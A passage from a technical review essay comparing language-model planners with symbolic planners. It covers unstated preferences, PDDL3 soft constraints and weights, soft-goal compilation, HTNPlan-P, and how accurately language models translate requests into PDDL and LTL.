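On real users' data, the borrowed constraints removed most of GPT-4's advantage. For start and end times alone, the extended scheduler did better than GPT-4, violating 15.70% of expectations compared with 17.71% for GPT-4 and 35.83% for the original scheduler. It had help from GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4.

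GPT-4's remaining lead came from durations, where it violated 10.42% of the expectations and the extended scheduler violated 15.70%. The prompt to GPT-3.5 covered only start and end times, so the extended scheduler had no information about how long a meal or a film usually lasts. Adding a question about durations would probably have narrowed the gap.

A language model can therefore supply common habits to a symbolic planner without writing the plan. When GPT-4 wrote the plan itself, nobody had to ask it about durations. This is an advantage because the hard part of specifying a task is knowing in advance which questions to ask. In this study, though, GPT-4 also dropped more of what people had asked for. Its plans included 89% of the real users' events, compared with 99% for the extended scheduler.

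The user sessions need a similar correction. Participants compared the language model with the extended scheduler and never rated the version that serves dinner in the morning. The extended scheduler had trouble even with the 59 well-defined requests, which left nothing unstated. It received positive ratings on 24 of them, and the language model on 36. Those requests account for 12 of the language model's 25 additional positive ratings across all 113 requests.

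A scheduler can plan a 30-minute lunch, but to act on a request it needed a program to turn the participant's message into constraints. Li and colleagues acknowledge that both this program and the constraint language were limited. The language model read the messages directly, so its lead on well-defined requests points to a better language interface. Its 11-rating lead on open-ended requests is better evidence for the argument about unstated preferences, but even that evidence is mixed. For example, one participant mentioned rain at about 10:00 and asked what to prepare, a question a scheduler cannot answer.

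The language-model planner's worked example had breakfast at 7:00 and dinner at 18:00, so the planner may have copied those times. The example did not include lunch, so GPT-4 must have placed it at 13:00 on some other basis. Extra training in following instructions may also have helped. On the synthetic data, the largest GPT-3 model, trained on web and other general text, violated 20.28% of the common-sense expectations, while a GPT-3.5 model of the same size with the extra training violated 15.49%. The extra training either taught the model more about habits or made it better at applying what it already knew, and these scores cannot show which.

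The common-sense scores measure how well a plan matches the researchers' idea of an ordinary day. They show that the GPT models of 2023 had learned roughly when people eat and work, and used this when they planned. The researchers did not test whether the participants wanted an ordinary day.

### Human comparisons since 2023

In a later study, *Planning in the Dark*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025) asked people to rank plans from a system they had built and plans written directly by a language model. In their system, several instances of a language model wrote PDDL actions from a prose description, a filter discarded the versions that matched the description poorly, and a symbolic planner used the rest to find plans. The model that wrote plans directly explored several lines of reasoning and ranked the results by its own stated confidence.

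Four people with long experience of PDDL ranked five plans for each problem without knowing where each came from. One plan came from a reference PDDL model, two from the hybrid system and two from the language model. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.79 for the reference plan, 2.97 for the hybrid plans and 3.62 for the language model's plans. On this evidence, experts preferred the plans from symbolic planners.

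But the assessors were judging whether each plan would feasibly solve the problem, so a plan that doesn't work should rank low however well it matches people's habits. The ranking therefore combines validity with anything else the assessors liked.

The exception was a domain modelled on dungeon games, where the assessors preferred the language model's plans to both the hybrid's and the reference plan. The language model's plans always included picking up a sword, which the problem did not require. The symbolic planner left this step out because it would have made the plan longer. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to players' habit of equipping themselves before going further in such games.

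This is the clearest case of the argument working as its supporters describe. The plan included an action that was familiar from habit but that the goal did not need, and people liked the plan better for it. However, the evidence comes from one domain with four assessors, and the explanation came after the result. The assessors may also have believed that the sword was necessary, in which case they misunderstood the problem rather than expressing a preference.

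The study also shows how a language model can pass such habits to a symbolic planner. In a domain about shelving books, different instances of the same language model wrote different PDDL models. Some allowed only books of the same category to be stacked together, while others had no such rule. A symbolic planner using the first kind of PDDL model will keep the categories together even if the user never mentioned them. The variation shows that the language model's training text did not establish which arrangement a reader wants.

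Huang and colleagues first released their paper in September 2024, and their main experiments used GLM, an open model of that period. Later work has not filled the gap. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) showed people plans of both kinds but studied trust. *ItinBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with a simple route-planning algorithm on city trips, using computed measures such as unnecessary travel distance. Corrêa and colleagues tested much stronger models but measured only the plans' validity and length.

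The shortage has a practical cause. *LAPPI* (2025) describes a travel planner in which a language model helps a person define the problem and an optimiser solves it. The researchers considered comparing it with the optimiser alone but decided against it, because an optimiser needs a complete problem before it can start. An experimenter who compares a symbolic planner with a language model on unstated preferences must write the formal problem, and so must decide how much common sense to include. If they include too little, the symbolic planner's plans look foolish, as in the early dinner, and if they include too much, they remove the difference the experiment was meant to measure.

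As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study in which people compare valid plans from a current language model with valid plans from a symbolic planner and choose which they would rather have carried out. The claim that people would prefer the language model's plans is plausible but untested.

### How often newer models meet unstated requirements

A newer study, *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), tested language models by themselves. It gave 16 models 205 simulated phone tasks in which a short request leaves a further requirement unstated. For instance, "Delete old documents to free up space" implicitly excludes active projects and files that have no backup. The models could inspect the phone but could not ask the user anything. A model passed a task only if it met every item on a checklist, usually of three to five items.

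The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 38.5%. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, more than the newer GPT-5.1 (20.5%) and GPT-5.2 (33.7%). All of these models now have successors, which may score higher.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so these figures don't measure how often models fail everyday requests. The pass rates also don't count partial successes, and GPT-5.2-pro met an average of 72.7% of the items on each checklist. The researchers based the requirements on their own views of what users expect. Two independent experts reviewed every task, but the researchers accept that people of other ages and cultures may expect different things.

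Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts in which a model had met some of the requirements and could have discovered the rest. The model often acted without first looking for relevant facts, such as a calendar conflict. In one task, two people want to share a pair of wireless earphones to listen to a podcast. The phone is set to stereo, with the balance shifted heavily to the right. The model should switch to mono and centre the balance so that each person hears the whole podcast at a similar volume. It may know from its training that shared earphones call for mono sound, but it has to check the phone's settings to find out that the balance is off.

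Knowing people's habits is therefore not enough to satisfy preferences that depend on circumstances. In the kitchen, likewise, a language model might know that people keep knives off hot toasters but still fail to check whether this toaster is on. Even so, these results do not favour the symbolic planner. If its formal goal were only to connect the earphones, it would connect them and stop, satisfying any hidden requirement only by chance.

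### Usual behaviour and what one person wants

The step from habits to preferences is the weakest part of the argument. People often want the usual thing, and it is a sensible guess when a planner has no information about someone, but it can be wrong for any particular person.

Suppose a nurse who works nights gives a planner a list of events that includes breakfast, but doesn't mention her shifts. A language model will probably put breakfast in the morning, when she is going to bed. That schedule would pass the common-sense measure Li and colleagues used, but breakfast at 17:00 would count as a violation. They acknowledge this problem, noting that an evening language class is uncommon but may be perfectly acceptable, and they describe the constraints on a person's day as extremely personal.

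A language model's defaults could even harm people with unusual lives. A symbolic planner with no information about breakfast might place it well or badly, depending on its objective and tie-breaking. A language model that strongly favors typical schedules would tend to make the same mistake every day, and the plan would look reasonable to anyone who didn't know the nurse.

Filling in what a person left out can also go wrong, because the person may have left it out on purpose. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), users asked a language model to change a robot's plan. They rated the result as only partly satisfying for four of 24 requests, in some cases because the model had made changes they had not asked for. The numbers are small, but they show that adding unrequested actions, which helped in the dungeon, can also displease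 users when the additions don't match their preferences.

A planner cannot determine which of these cases it is in by using more text about what people in general do. Li and colleagues suggest giving the planner more of the user's own context, including their life situation, their habits and how they handled similar constraints on earlier days. For the nurse, a single fact about her shifts would help the planner more than any amount of information about when other people eat breakfast.

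## Writing preferences into the planning problem

The owner in the kitchen may know before the robot starts that nothing should go on the toaster and that knives belong in the drawer. A symbolic planner can account for these preferences if someone writes them into the formal problem alongside the goal. Planning researchers developed languages and search methods for this long before language models could write plans. Their planners handle written preferences well, but writing the preferences is difficult.

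### What a formal preference has to specify

A preference can be written as a hard or a soft constraint. A plan that breaks a hard constraint is invalid, so if no plan can satisfy the constraint, the planner returns nothing. A plan that breaks a soft constraint is still valid but incurs a penalty. The choice depends on whether, if the preference couldn't be met, its owner would rather have no plan or one that breaks it.

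The writer must also decide which states the preference is about, such as only the final state ("The knife is in the drawer") or every state along the way ("Nothing goes on the toaster").

The last decision is how important the preference is compared with everything else the owner wants, including a short plan. A numerical weight allows trade-offs, such as accepting up to five extra actions to have the knife put away. A ranking gives only an order of importance. If the owner ranks a tidy knife above a short plan, the robot will put the knife away even if the drawer is at the other end of the house. If the owner ranks them the other way round, the robot will put the knife away only when that takes no extra actions. A simple ranking cannot express "put it away unless that's a lot of trouble", but the owner doesn't have to decide how many extra actions are too many.

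### PDDL3

The standard language for such preferences is PDDL3, which Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long designed for the fifth International Planning Competition in 2006. Earlier versions of PDDL could measure a plan's quality by its number of actions, its duration or its use of resources such as fuel. In *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long (2006) considered these criteria insufficient. They added conditions on the states a plan passes through and a way to make any goal or condition soft.

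A plan of n actions passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_n. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) defines each operator by the states in which its conditions, φ and ψ, must hold.

| Operator | A plan satisfies it if | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| at end φ | φ holds in s_n | The knife is in the drawer when the robot finishes |
| always φ | φ holds in every state from s₀ to s_n | Nothing is ever on the toaster |
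| sometime φ | φ holds in at least one state | The window is open at some point, to air the room |
| sometime-before φ ψ | whenever φ holds, ψ held in an earlier state | The robot holds the fork before it holds the knife |
| at-most-once φ | φ holds during at most one unbroken run of states | The fridge is open only once |
| always-within t φ ψ | whenever φ holds, ψ holds then or within time t | The fridge is closed within a minute of being open |

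In the 2023 household experiment, Fast Downward never received a request like the fork example, although a planner that supports *sometime-before* could have accepted one.

*Always* resembles Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rule, except that it also covers conditions that don't hold at the start. If a loaf is on the toaster when the robot starts, every plan breaks "nothing is ever on the toaster", so the condition can't help the planner choose between plans.

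Goals and constraints in PDDL3 are hard unless the writer labels them *preference*. When checking whether a plan is valid, PDDL3 treats every preference as true, so breaking one never makes the plan invalid. It affects only the plan's score, called the metric, which the planner tries to minimise or maximise. The metric is a formula that can include *is-violated*, the number of preferences with a given name that the plan breaks, which the writer multiplies by a weight.

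### The knife example with penalties

Suppose the owner sets a penalty v for ever having anything on the toaster and a penalty w for not having the knife in the drawer at the end. The relevant parts of the PDDL3 problem might look like this, with numbers in place of v and w in a real file:

```
(:goal (and (on plate table)
            (preference knife-away (in knife drawer))))
(:constraints
  (preference toaster-clear
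    (always (forall (?x - item) (not (on ?x toaster))))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (total-cost)
     (* v (is-violated toaster-clear))
     (* w (is-violated knife-away))))
```

Having the plate on the table is still a hard goal. The term *total-cost* is the sum of the action costs, which are still 1 each. The table shows the totals for the three plans from the unweighted example and for a fourth, in which the robot rests the knife on the toaster while it opens the drawer.

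| Plan | Total | v = 1, w = 2 | v = 1, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife stays on the toaster | 4 + v + w | 7 | 9 |
| Knife stays on the counter | 4 + w | **6** | 8 |
| Knife goes in the drawer, by way of the counter | 7 | 7 | **7** |
| Knife goes in the drawer, by way of the toaster | 7 + v | 8 | 8 |

Without v, the toaster and counter plans tie at 4 + w, so any positive v rules out the toaster plan. The same penalty separates the two drawer plans, although they end in identical states, because *always* also applies to the intermediate states.

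The drawer plan beats the counter plan only if 7 is less than 4 + w, so w must be greater than 3. With w = 2, an optimal planner leaves the knife on the counter, and with w = 4, it puts the knife in the drawer. With w = 3, the two plans tie, and which one the planner returns depends on arbitrary details of its search.

A tiny v is enough to keep the knife off the toaster only because the counter is just as convenient. If the counter had no free space, the robot could carry the knife to the table, put it down there and come back for the plate. That plan takes six actions and has a cost of 6 + w. The toaster plan still has a cost of 4 + v + w, which is lower whenever v is less than 2. With v = 1, the knife ends up on the toaster again, which a hard constraint would have prevented.

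Small differences in wording also change the total. Gerevini and Long give the example of a preference that every tourist visits Paris. If "every tourist" is inside the preference, a plan in which five tourists miss Paris has one violation. If it is outside, PDDL3 creates a separate preference for each tourist, and the same plan has five violations.

The toaster preference above is of the first type. The owner's penalty is v whether the robot puts one object on the toaster or six, and whether they stay there for a moment or all day. Once the knife is on the toaster, the planner can put the fork there too at no extra penalty. Gerevini and Long acknowledge that PDDL3 does not measure degrees of violation, and suggest measuring how long a plan breaks an *always* condition as a possible extension.

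### How an ordinary planner can handle soft goals

Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, prove that a planning problem with soft goals can be rewritten so that any planner that handles action costs can solve it. Soft goals therefore don't require a new type of search, even though the planner must decide which goals to pursue as well as how to reach them.

In their version, a soft goal p earns the plan a reward u(p) if it is true at the end. The utility of a plan π is the sum of its rewards minus its cost:

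u(π) = Σ u(p) over the soft goals π achieves − c(π).

Losing a reward of 4 has the same effect on the ranking of plans as paying a penalty of 4, so the owner's w can serve as the reward for a knife in the drawer. The rewriting then takes four steps:

1. For each soft goal p, add a new hard goal p′, which is false at the start.
2. Add an action called *end*, which costs nothing. After it, the planner can no longer use any of the original actions.
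3. Add an action *collect(p)*, which the planner can use only after *end* and only if p is true. It makes p′ true and costs nothing.
4. Add an action *forgo(p)*, which the planner can use only after *end* and only if p is false. It makes p′ true and costs u(p).

Every p′ is a hard goal, so a valid plan must either collect or forgo each soft goal. With w = 4, the counter plan becomes its four original actions, then *end*, then *forgo(knife in drawer)*, at a total cost of 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. The drawer plan becomes its seven actions, then *end*, then *collect(knife in drawer)*, at a total cost of 7 + 0 + 0 = 7. The totals are the same as before, but the problem now contains only actions, costs and hard goals.

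The *end* action prevents the planner from collecting a goal that the plan later undoes. Suppose the owner also wants the drawer closed at the end. The drawer starts closed, so without *end* the planner could collect that goal immediately and then have the robot open the drawer and leave it open.

The proof that the method works in general is short. Let π′ be the plan π with these extra actions added. Its cost is the cost of π plus the penalties for the soft goals it misses. Those penalties equal the sum of all the rewards minus the rewards that π earns, so

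c(π′) = c(π) + Σ u(p) over all soft goals − Σ u(p) over the soft goals π achieves = −u(π) + Σ u(p) over all soft goals.

The last sum is the same for every plan, so the plan with the lowest cost in the rewritten problem has the highest utility in the original one.

The toaster preference needs an extra step because it concerns the whole course of the plan. An engineer can add a fact called *toaster-used*, which becomes true when the robot puts anything on the toaster and then stays true. The preference becomes a soft goal that *toaster-used* is false at the end, with a penalty of v for forgoing it. More complicated conditions require tracking more facts. For "fork before knife", the problem must record whether the robot has already held the fork.

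*HTN Planning with Preferences* (Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith, 2009) does this bookkeeping with a finite automaton for each preference. The automaton changes state as the plan proceeds and ends in an accepting state if the plan satisfies the preference. *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini) extends the direct method to PDDL3's full set of qualitative preferences.

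Keyder and Geffner also found that the method works well in practice, with one refinement. A plan with ten soft goals could collect or forgo them in 3,628,800 equivalent orders, so they fixed a single order to keep the planner from searching through the rest. They used problems from the 2006 and 2008 competitions to compare ordinary planners on the rewritten versions with specialist planners on the originals. Among optimal planners, the best ordinary one solved 78 of 180 problems and the best specialist solved 71.

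The difference was larger for satisficing planners. LAMA, an ordinary planner, found the best plan for 97 of the 110 rewritten problems (98 according to the paper's text), while the best specialist planner did so for 34 of the originals. The planners are old, but the result still matters because it shows that a general-purpose planner can work with preferences once someone has written them down with their penalties. Improvements in ordinary planning therefore also benefit planning with preferences.

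### A planner built for preferences

Some preferences are about how to do a task. A traveller might want to pay for a rental car with one credit card, because it includes collision cover, and for a flight with another, because it earns points. PDDL3 has no direct way to express this because its conditions describe states, not actions or the larger tasks they belong to. Sohrabi and colleagues extended PDDL3 and built a planner, HTNPlan-P, that can use such preferences.

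HTNPlan-P works with a hierarchical task network, or HTN. A person supplies a set of tasks and one or more methods for breaking each task into smaller ones. "Arrange travel" might divide into transport, accommodation and local transport, and the planner can arrange the transport by rail or air. It keeps dividing tasks until only basic actions remain, such as booking a particular flight. The traveller can state preferences about any level of this hierarchy, such as never paying by MasterCard, going by rail if the destination is close, or finishing the transport arrangements before starting on the hotel.

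Sohrabi and colleagues keep preferences separate from methods so that many users with different preferences can share one set of methods. Adapting a robot to each household would then take less work, since only the preferences would need rewriting.

The planner searches by branch and bound. It finds one complete plan, records its score and then looks for a better one. For each partial plan, it calculates an optimistic score by assuming that the rest of the plan will satisfy every preference still achievable. If this score is no better than the best complete plan's score so far, the planner abandons the partial plan.

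In the kitchen, suppose v is 10 and w is 4, and the planner has found the counter plan, which scores 8. Any plan that starts by putting the knife on the toaster scores at least 11, from one action and one penalty. Later actions can't remove that penalty, so the planner discards every plan that starts this way. It keeps the partial plans that might still put the knife in the drawer, and eventually finds the drawer plan, which scores 7.

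HTNPlan-P also uses a pessimistic score to find good plans early, counting a preference as satisfied only if no later action can break it. In its best configuration, it looks ahead by roughly completing some partial plans and comparing their scores. These estimates can be wrong, so the planner can guarantee an optimal plan only by continuing until it has searched or safely discarded every possibility.

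Sohrabi and colleagues tested HTNPlan-P on 81 problems in three domains, some with more than 100 preferences. With lookahead, it matched or beat every other planner on 71 of them. The two rival planners, which had led the preference events at the 2006 planning competition, did so on 21 and 13. HTNPlan-P had an advantage because its methods contained human advice about how to do the tasks.

"Better" here means a better score on the metric. The researchers generated the travel preferences automatically, and no traveller judged the plans. The experiment shows that HTNPlan-P is good at satisfying the preferences it receives, but it doesn't test whether those preferences and their weights describe what anyone wants.

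### Where the weights come from

In the kitchen, w is the number of robot actions that a knife in the drawer is worth. Few owners have considered what that number should be. For this task they don't need an exact answer, since any w above 3 gives the drawer plan. But a robot will use the same number for other tasks. If the drawer were in the next room, putting the knife away would take two more actions, and w = 4 would leave it on the counter. An owner who chose 4 for the first task might or might not be happy with that.

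The problem remains if the owner leaves out the weight, because in PDDL3 Gerevini and Long give any unnamed preference a weight of 1. An owner who wrote only that the knife should be in the drawer would get the counter plan, which scores 5 compared with 7 for the drawer plan, where lower is better.

It is also difficult to make one preference take priority over everything else. Its penalty must exceed any saving that a plan could make by breaking it, and the writer may have no way of knowing how large that saving could be. Gerevini and Long offer a mathematical trick for a condition C that should always matter more than the plan's duration T:

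minimise is-violated(C) + (1 − 1/T).

If T is at least 1, the second part is at least 0 and below 1, however long the plan takes. A plan that satisfies C therefore scores below 1, and a plan that breaks it scores 1 or more. Duration matters only when comparing plans that both satisfy C or both break it, so the formula cannot express that a long enough delay would justify breaking C.

Some costs and rewards have no common unit. David Smith, a NASA researcher who wrote about planning for the Mars Exploration Rovers, discusses this problem in *Planning as an Iterative Process* (Smith, 2012). A rover uses limited energy and data storage to make scientific observations. A planner can't meaningfully subtract the energy used from the value of the observations unless someone has decided how much scientific value a unit of energy is worth. Smith argues that research on choosing between goals had largely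 ignored this harder problem and concentrated on cases where costs and rewards are directly comparable.

### Whether penalties add up

The metrics above add up a penalty for each violation. This can give bad results when a planner must break either one serious preference or many minor ones. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a knife within a toddler's reach and 1 for each unfolded napkin. A planner that must choose between one reachable knife and eleven unfolded napkins will leave the knife within reach. The owner could raise the knife penalty to 1,000 or make keeping the knife out of reach a hard constraint, but has to realise in advance that the two preferences might conflict.

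Adding up penalties also assumes that each violation is just as bad whatever else happens. A knife on the counter or a toddler in the kitchen might not matter alone, but the combination does. Keyder and Geffner show that a planner can handle this too, by attaching a penalty to the combination. The difficulty is again the amount of writing, because ten conditions form 45 pairs and someone has to decide which pairs need a penalty.

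When preferences conflict, the planner compares the penalties for violating them. In a competition problem that Gerevini and Long describe, trucks buy goods at markets and take them to depots. Some preferences reward storing as much as possible of each type, while others require that the stock of type 3 never exceed the stock of type 5. Suppose the markets have only two units of type 5. Storing a third unit of type 3 would reduce the penalty for low stocks from 10 to 8 but add a penalty of 13 for breaking the balance, so the planner leaves that unit at the market. The designers intended this, because they considered the balance very important and set the penalties accordingly. Someone who had chosen the two penalties on separate occasions might be surprised by the result.

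Preferences can also be combined in ways other than addition. Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011), in *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, describe a language in which the user lists alternatives in order and rates how far each is from ideal. Their example is Claire, who is tired and hungry. For food, she rates spaghetti 0 (ideal), pizza 0.4 and crêpes 0.5. For convenience, she rates a takeaway 0, cooking without leaving home 0.2, a restaurant 0.7 and cooking after a trip out 0.9. The ratings could also be words, from "best" to "worst". The user then chooses a rule for combining the two lists.

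The rule for combining ratings can change which dinner is chosen for Claire. Suppose lower ratings are better, and she can either shop for ingredients and cook spaghetti, which rates 0 for food and 0.9 for convenience, or eat crêpes at a restaurant, which rates 0.5 and 0.7. Adding the ratings favours the spaghetti, with a total of 0.9 against 1.2. A rule that puts food first and uses convenience only to break ties also favours the spaghetti. A rule that compares the worst rating of each option favours the crêpes, with 0.7 against 0.9.

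Bienvenu and colleagues built a planner for this language, PPLAN. It uses A\* search with an admissible estimate, so it can find the best plan under the user's rule for combining preferences. But the user must still choose that rule, and Claire may have no opinion about it until she sees which dinner each rule leads to.

### Preferences that nobody thought of

With v = 1 and w = 4, the planner puts the knife in the drawer and leaves the drawer open. Closing it would take an eighth action, and nothing in the problem rewards that. An omitted preference in effect has a weight of zero. The planner treats that weight as fixed, so nothing prompts it to ask about the preference.

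Adding the missing preference can force the owner to change the weights of existing ones. Suppose the owner notices the open drawer and adds a penalty of 2 for leaving it open. Putting the knife away and closing the drawer now costs 8. The counter plan never opens the drawer, so it still costs 4 + w. The owner chose w = 4 to get the knife into the drawer, but at that value the counter plan also costs 8, and the two plans tie. To be sure that the knife is put away and the drawer closed, the owner must also raise w above 4, even though they care no more about the knife than before.

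### Revising the problem after seeing a plan

Smith argues that it is a mistake to expect complete preferences before planning begins. During the first year of the rover mission, scientists and engineers met every Martian night to decide what each rover would do the next day. They wanted different measurements in different places, and more of them than the rovers had time or energy for. At first they did not know what was achievable, how much each goal was worth compared with the others, or what they preferred. They worked this out by proposing and examining options.

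Smith proposes bringing the planner into this process early. It would offer several plans that differ in important ways, and the scientists would respond by adding constraints, such as keeping activities A, B and C but doing A before 4 pm. The planner would then revise its plans, and the cycle would repeat until the scientists were satisfied. Smith expects this to work better than questioning the scientists directly, which would be slow and annoying and would miss preferences they don't know they have. He also notes that people in this position usually pick out parts of a plan to keep or change, and rarely choose one whole plan over another.

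The planner would also have to answer questions, including why it had not satisfied a particular preference. Smith suggests that it could plan again with that preference enforced and compare the two results. In the kitchen with w = 2, it would answer that putting the knife away takes three more actions and the owner had valued it at two. This is much easier for the owner than choosing w in advance, because they can see how many more actions it takes to put the knife away and decide whether that is worth it.

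This answers the problem of weights well, but only partly answers the problem of missing preferences. An owner who sees the open drawer in the plan can object before the robot acts. But the owner has to read the plan closely enough to notice, and will miss a fault that doesn't show in the list of actions, such as a hot toaster. A team of scientists can spend an evening on one day's plan for a rover, but few people would spend that long on a robot's plan to fetch a plate. Smith also observes that the scientists' preferences depended heavily on the rover's current state and resources, and changed as they made discoveries, so constraints from one day may not suit the next.

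He argues from experience with rover missions and did not test the proposed process against the usual one. The scientists' requests are easy to say in English, but he found such constraints awkward to express in PDDL3 and was unsure whether the planners of the time could handle them efficiently. Each round of criticism therefore needs a person or program to translate what people say about a plan into constraints the planner can use.

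## Turning a person's words into constraints a planner can use

Most people state their preferences in ordinary language. In the usual hybrid design, a language model translates what the person wants into a goal or constraint in PDDL or a similar language, and a symbolic planner then searches for a plan. Any plan the planner returns is certain to obey the hard constraints the language model wrote, but whether it does what the person asked depends on the translation.

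Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) surveyed about 80 works on such systems and related tools in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*. In about 30 papers, the language model writes only the task, either the goal alone or a complete file of objects, initial facts and goals. In about 15 it writes the domain, which defines the actions and their effects, and in about 15 others it writes both. Some systems translate in one step, while others generate several candidates or send error messages back to the model for repair. Tantakoun and colleagues conclude that these systems can produce PDDL that a planner accepts, but that it is still uncertain whether the PDDL matches people's goals.

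### One sentence, two translations

Suppose the kitchen owner asks the robot to bring the plate to the table and adds, "Keep the worktop tidy." As before, the robot is at the counter holding a knife, with the plate, the toaster and the closed drawer in reach. One language model might take the sentence to mean that no loose item should be on the counter at the end:

```
(forall (?x - item) (not (on ?x counter)))
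```

Another might take it to mean that the knife should be back where it belongs:

```
(in knife drawer)
```

Either line is added to the goal, which already requires the plate to be on the table. With the first line, an optimal planner returns the four-action toaster plan, because a knife on the toaster is not on the counter. With the second, it returns a seven-action plan that puts the knife in the drawer. The first translation is more literal, but it makes matters worse for the owner. The toaster and counter plans were tied before, and this line rules out the counter plan, so the toaster plan becomes the only optimal one.

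A validator accepts each plan for the problem it came from. It checks the plan against the PDDL files, which do not contain the owner's sentence.

Some mistranslations cause a visible failure. A model might use PDDL3's *always* operator to translate "keep" into a hard constraint that nothing is ever on the counter. The plate starts on the counter, so no plan can satisfy this constraint, and someone can see from the planner's failure that the problem is wrong. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists other errors that planners reliably expose, such as missing objects and inconsistent predicates. The translation that leads to the toaster plan has no errors of this kind.

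### How often translations match what was meant

Language models are much better at getting the syntax of PDDL right than its meaning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports correct syntax in more than 96% of cases but correct meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% on Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark. For linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for stating what must always or eventually be true, it reports an accuracy of 44.4%, or 86.11% when the system could clear up ambiguities with the user.

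Newer results vary with the task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) finds that current models were usually correct when they translated informal goals for testing video games, and attributes some failures to ambiguous wording. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) also reports good accuracy overall, but the models often reversed one if-then condition. They also often left out either the speaker or the listeners when they translated a requirement that only the person who started a call could talk, while everyone else could only listen.

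The complexity of the intended formula seems to affect translation success more than the length of the sentence does. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell as formulas became larger and their time conditions more deeply nested, while sentence length had a less consistent effect. A translation system also has to use the same names as the rest of the planning system. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, which often wrote well-formed formulas about facts that did not exist in the given context. Five worked examples raised its rate of correct syntax from 67.4% to 78.2%, but its rate of correct meaning only from 8.3% to 14.7%.

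More checking doesn't close the gap. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a problem file from a domain file and a task description. Their system accepted the file only if it parsed, fitted the domain and led to a plan that VAL approved, and if a critic, which was a second language model call, found no mismatch with the description. Otherwise the first model received feedback and tried again, up to twice.

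The researchers then compared the generated problems with reference versions, ignoring differences in object names. They found that passing all the checks and matching the reference could "diverge substantially". The main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern, especially on problems involving time and numbers. A mismatch is not always a mistake, because two PDDL files can describe the same task differently. But many of the descriptions came from templates that spelled out the objects, initial state and goal, so a vague request like the one about the worktop should be harder to translate.

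### The effect of one added constraint

In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder a one-sentence constraint makes a planning problem. They wrote 100 constraints for Blocksworld and 100 for CoinCollector, in which an agent searches a house for a coin, and paired each with one problem. The constraints could change the initial state or the goal, or restrict the actions or the states along the way. Under one action constraint, a robot that moved the red block had to move the yellow block immediately afterwards.

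Each model either wrote the plan itself or wrote a formal problem for a solver. VAL then checked the plan against PDDL that human annotators had written to include the constraint. This test can catch a mistranslation because it compares the plan with the intended constraint, not with the model's version of it. The table gives the percentage of correct plans for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model tested.

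| Method | Blocksworld, no constraint | Blocksworld, constraint | CoinCollector, no constraint | CoinCollector, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the plan | 98 | 59 | 93 | 57 |
| Writes PDDL | 97 | 60 | 90 | 52 |
| Writes PDDL, edits it, corrects errors | 97 | 76 | 88 | 57 |
| Writes PDDL3 | 95 | 58 | 93 | 48 |
| Writes PDDL3, edits it, corrects errors | 100 | 74 | 92 | 59 |

A one-sentence constraint lowered the model's scores by 21 to 45 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1's scores on Blocksworld also fell, from 91% to 54% when it planned directly, from 69% to 40% with PDDL and from 61% to 29% with PDDL3. Adding a symbolic planner therefore did not keep either model from misunderstanding a constraint. In this test, though, the models also had to write the action definitions, so some failures may have come from other parts of the file.

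The best results on Blocksworld came when the model first wrote PDDL without the constraint, then edited it to add the constraint, with up to three tries to fix any errors the software reported. Most of the gain came from the editing, which alone raised Gemini's score from 60% to 74%. The mistakes that remained after the fixes were mainly in meaning, such as leaving out a predicate the constraint needed.

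PDDL3 has operators for constraints on a whole plan, but it did no better than ordinary PDDL on the first attempt. Huang, Mohan and colleagues attribute this to more syntax and compilation errors, probably because the models had seen less PDDL3 in training. With editing and error correction, Gemini's PDDL3 scores came within two points of its PDDL scores in both domains. PDDL3's constraint syntax still cannot express the rule about the red and yellow blocks, because that rule restricts actions.

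Familiar words also helped. When the researchers replaced the names in Blocksworld with meaningless ones, Gemini still wrote PDDL that led to a correct plan for every problem without a constraint. On problems with a constraint, it scored 31%, about half its score with the original names. It could copy the structure of a well-described task even when the words were meaningless, but adding a new rule was much harder.

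The researchers left ambiguous constraints for future work, so every sentence in the test had one intended meaning. Gemini 3 Flash is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may lose less. But ambiguity would still be a problem for a model that made no mistakes with clear sentences.

### PlanCritic: searching for a better translation

In *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance*, Burns, Hughes and Sycara (2024) treat the language model's first translation as a rough draft. Their system, PlanCritic, makes many variations of the draft and searches for one whose plan fits the person's words. In the main test, debris blocks the waterways after a disaster, and the plan must clear a route so that a salvage vessel can move a derelict ship. A scout vessel has to find underwater debris before another vessel can remove it.

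PlanCritic works as follows:

1. The user reads an initial plan and comments on it, for example by asking that the route to the endpoint be clear within five hours.
2. GPT-4 restates the comment using the names in the PDDL problem, then writes it as a PDDL3 constraint. The five-hour request becomes a condition that the route is always unblocked after time step 5.
3. PlanCritic creates a population of 20 altered constraint sets. An alteration can add a random constraint, remove or negate an existing one, or change its objects or its operator, such as from *always* to *sometime*.
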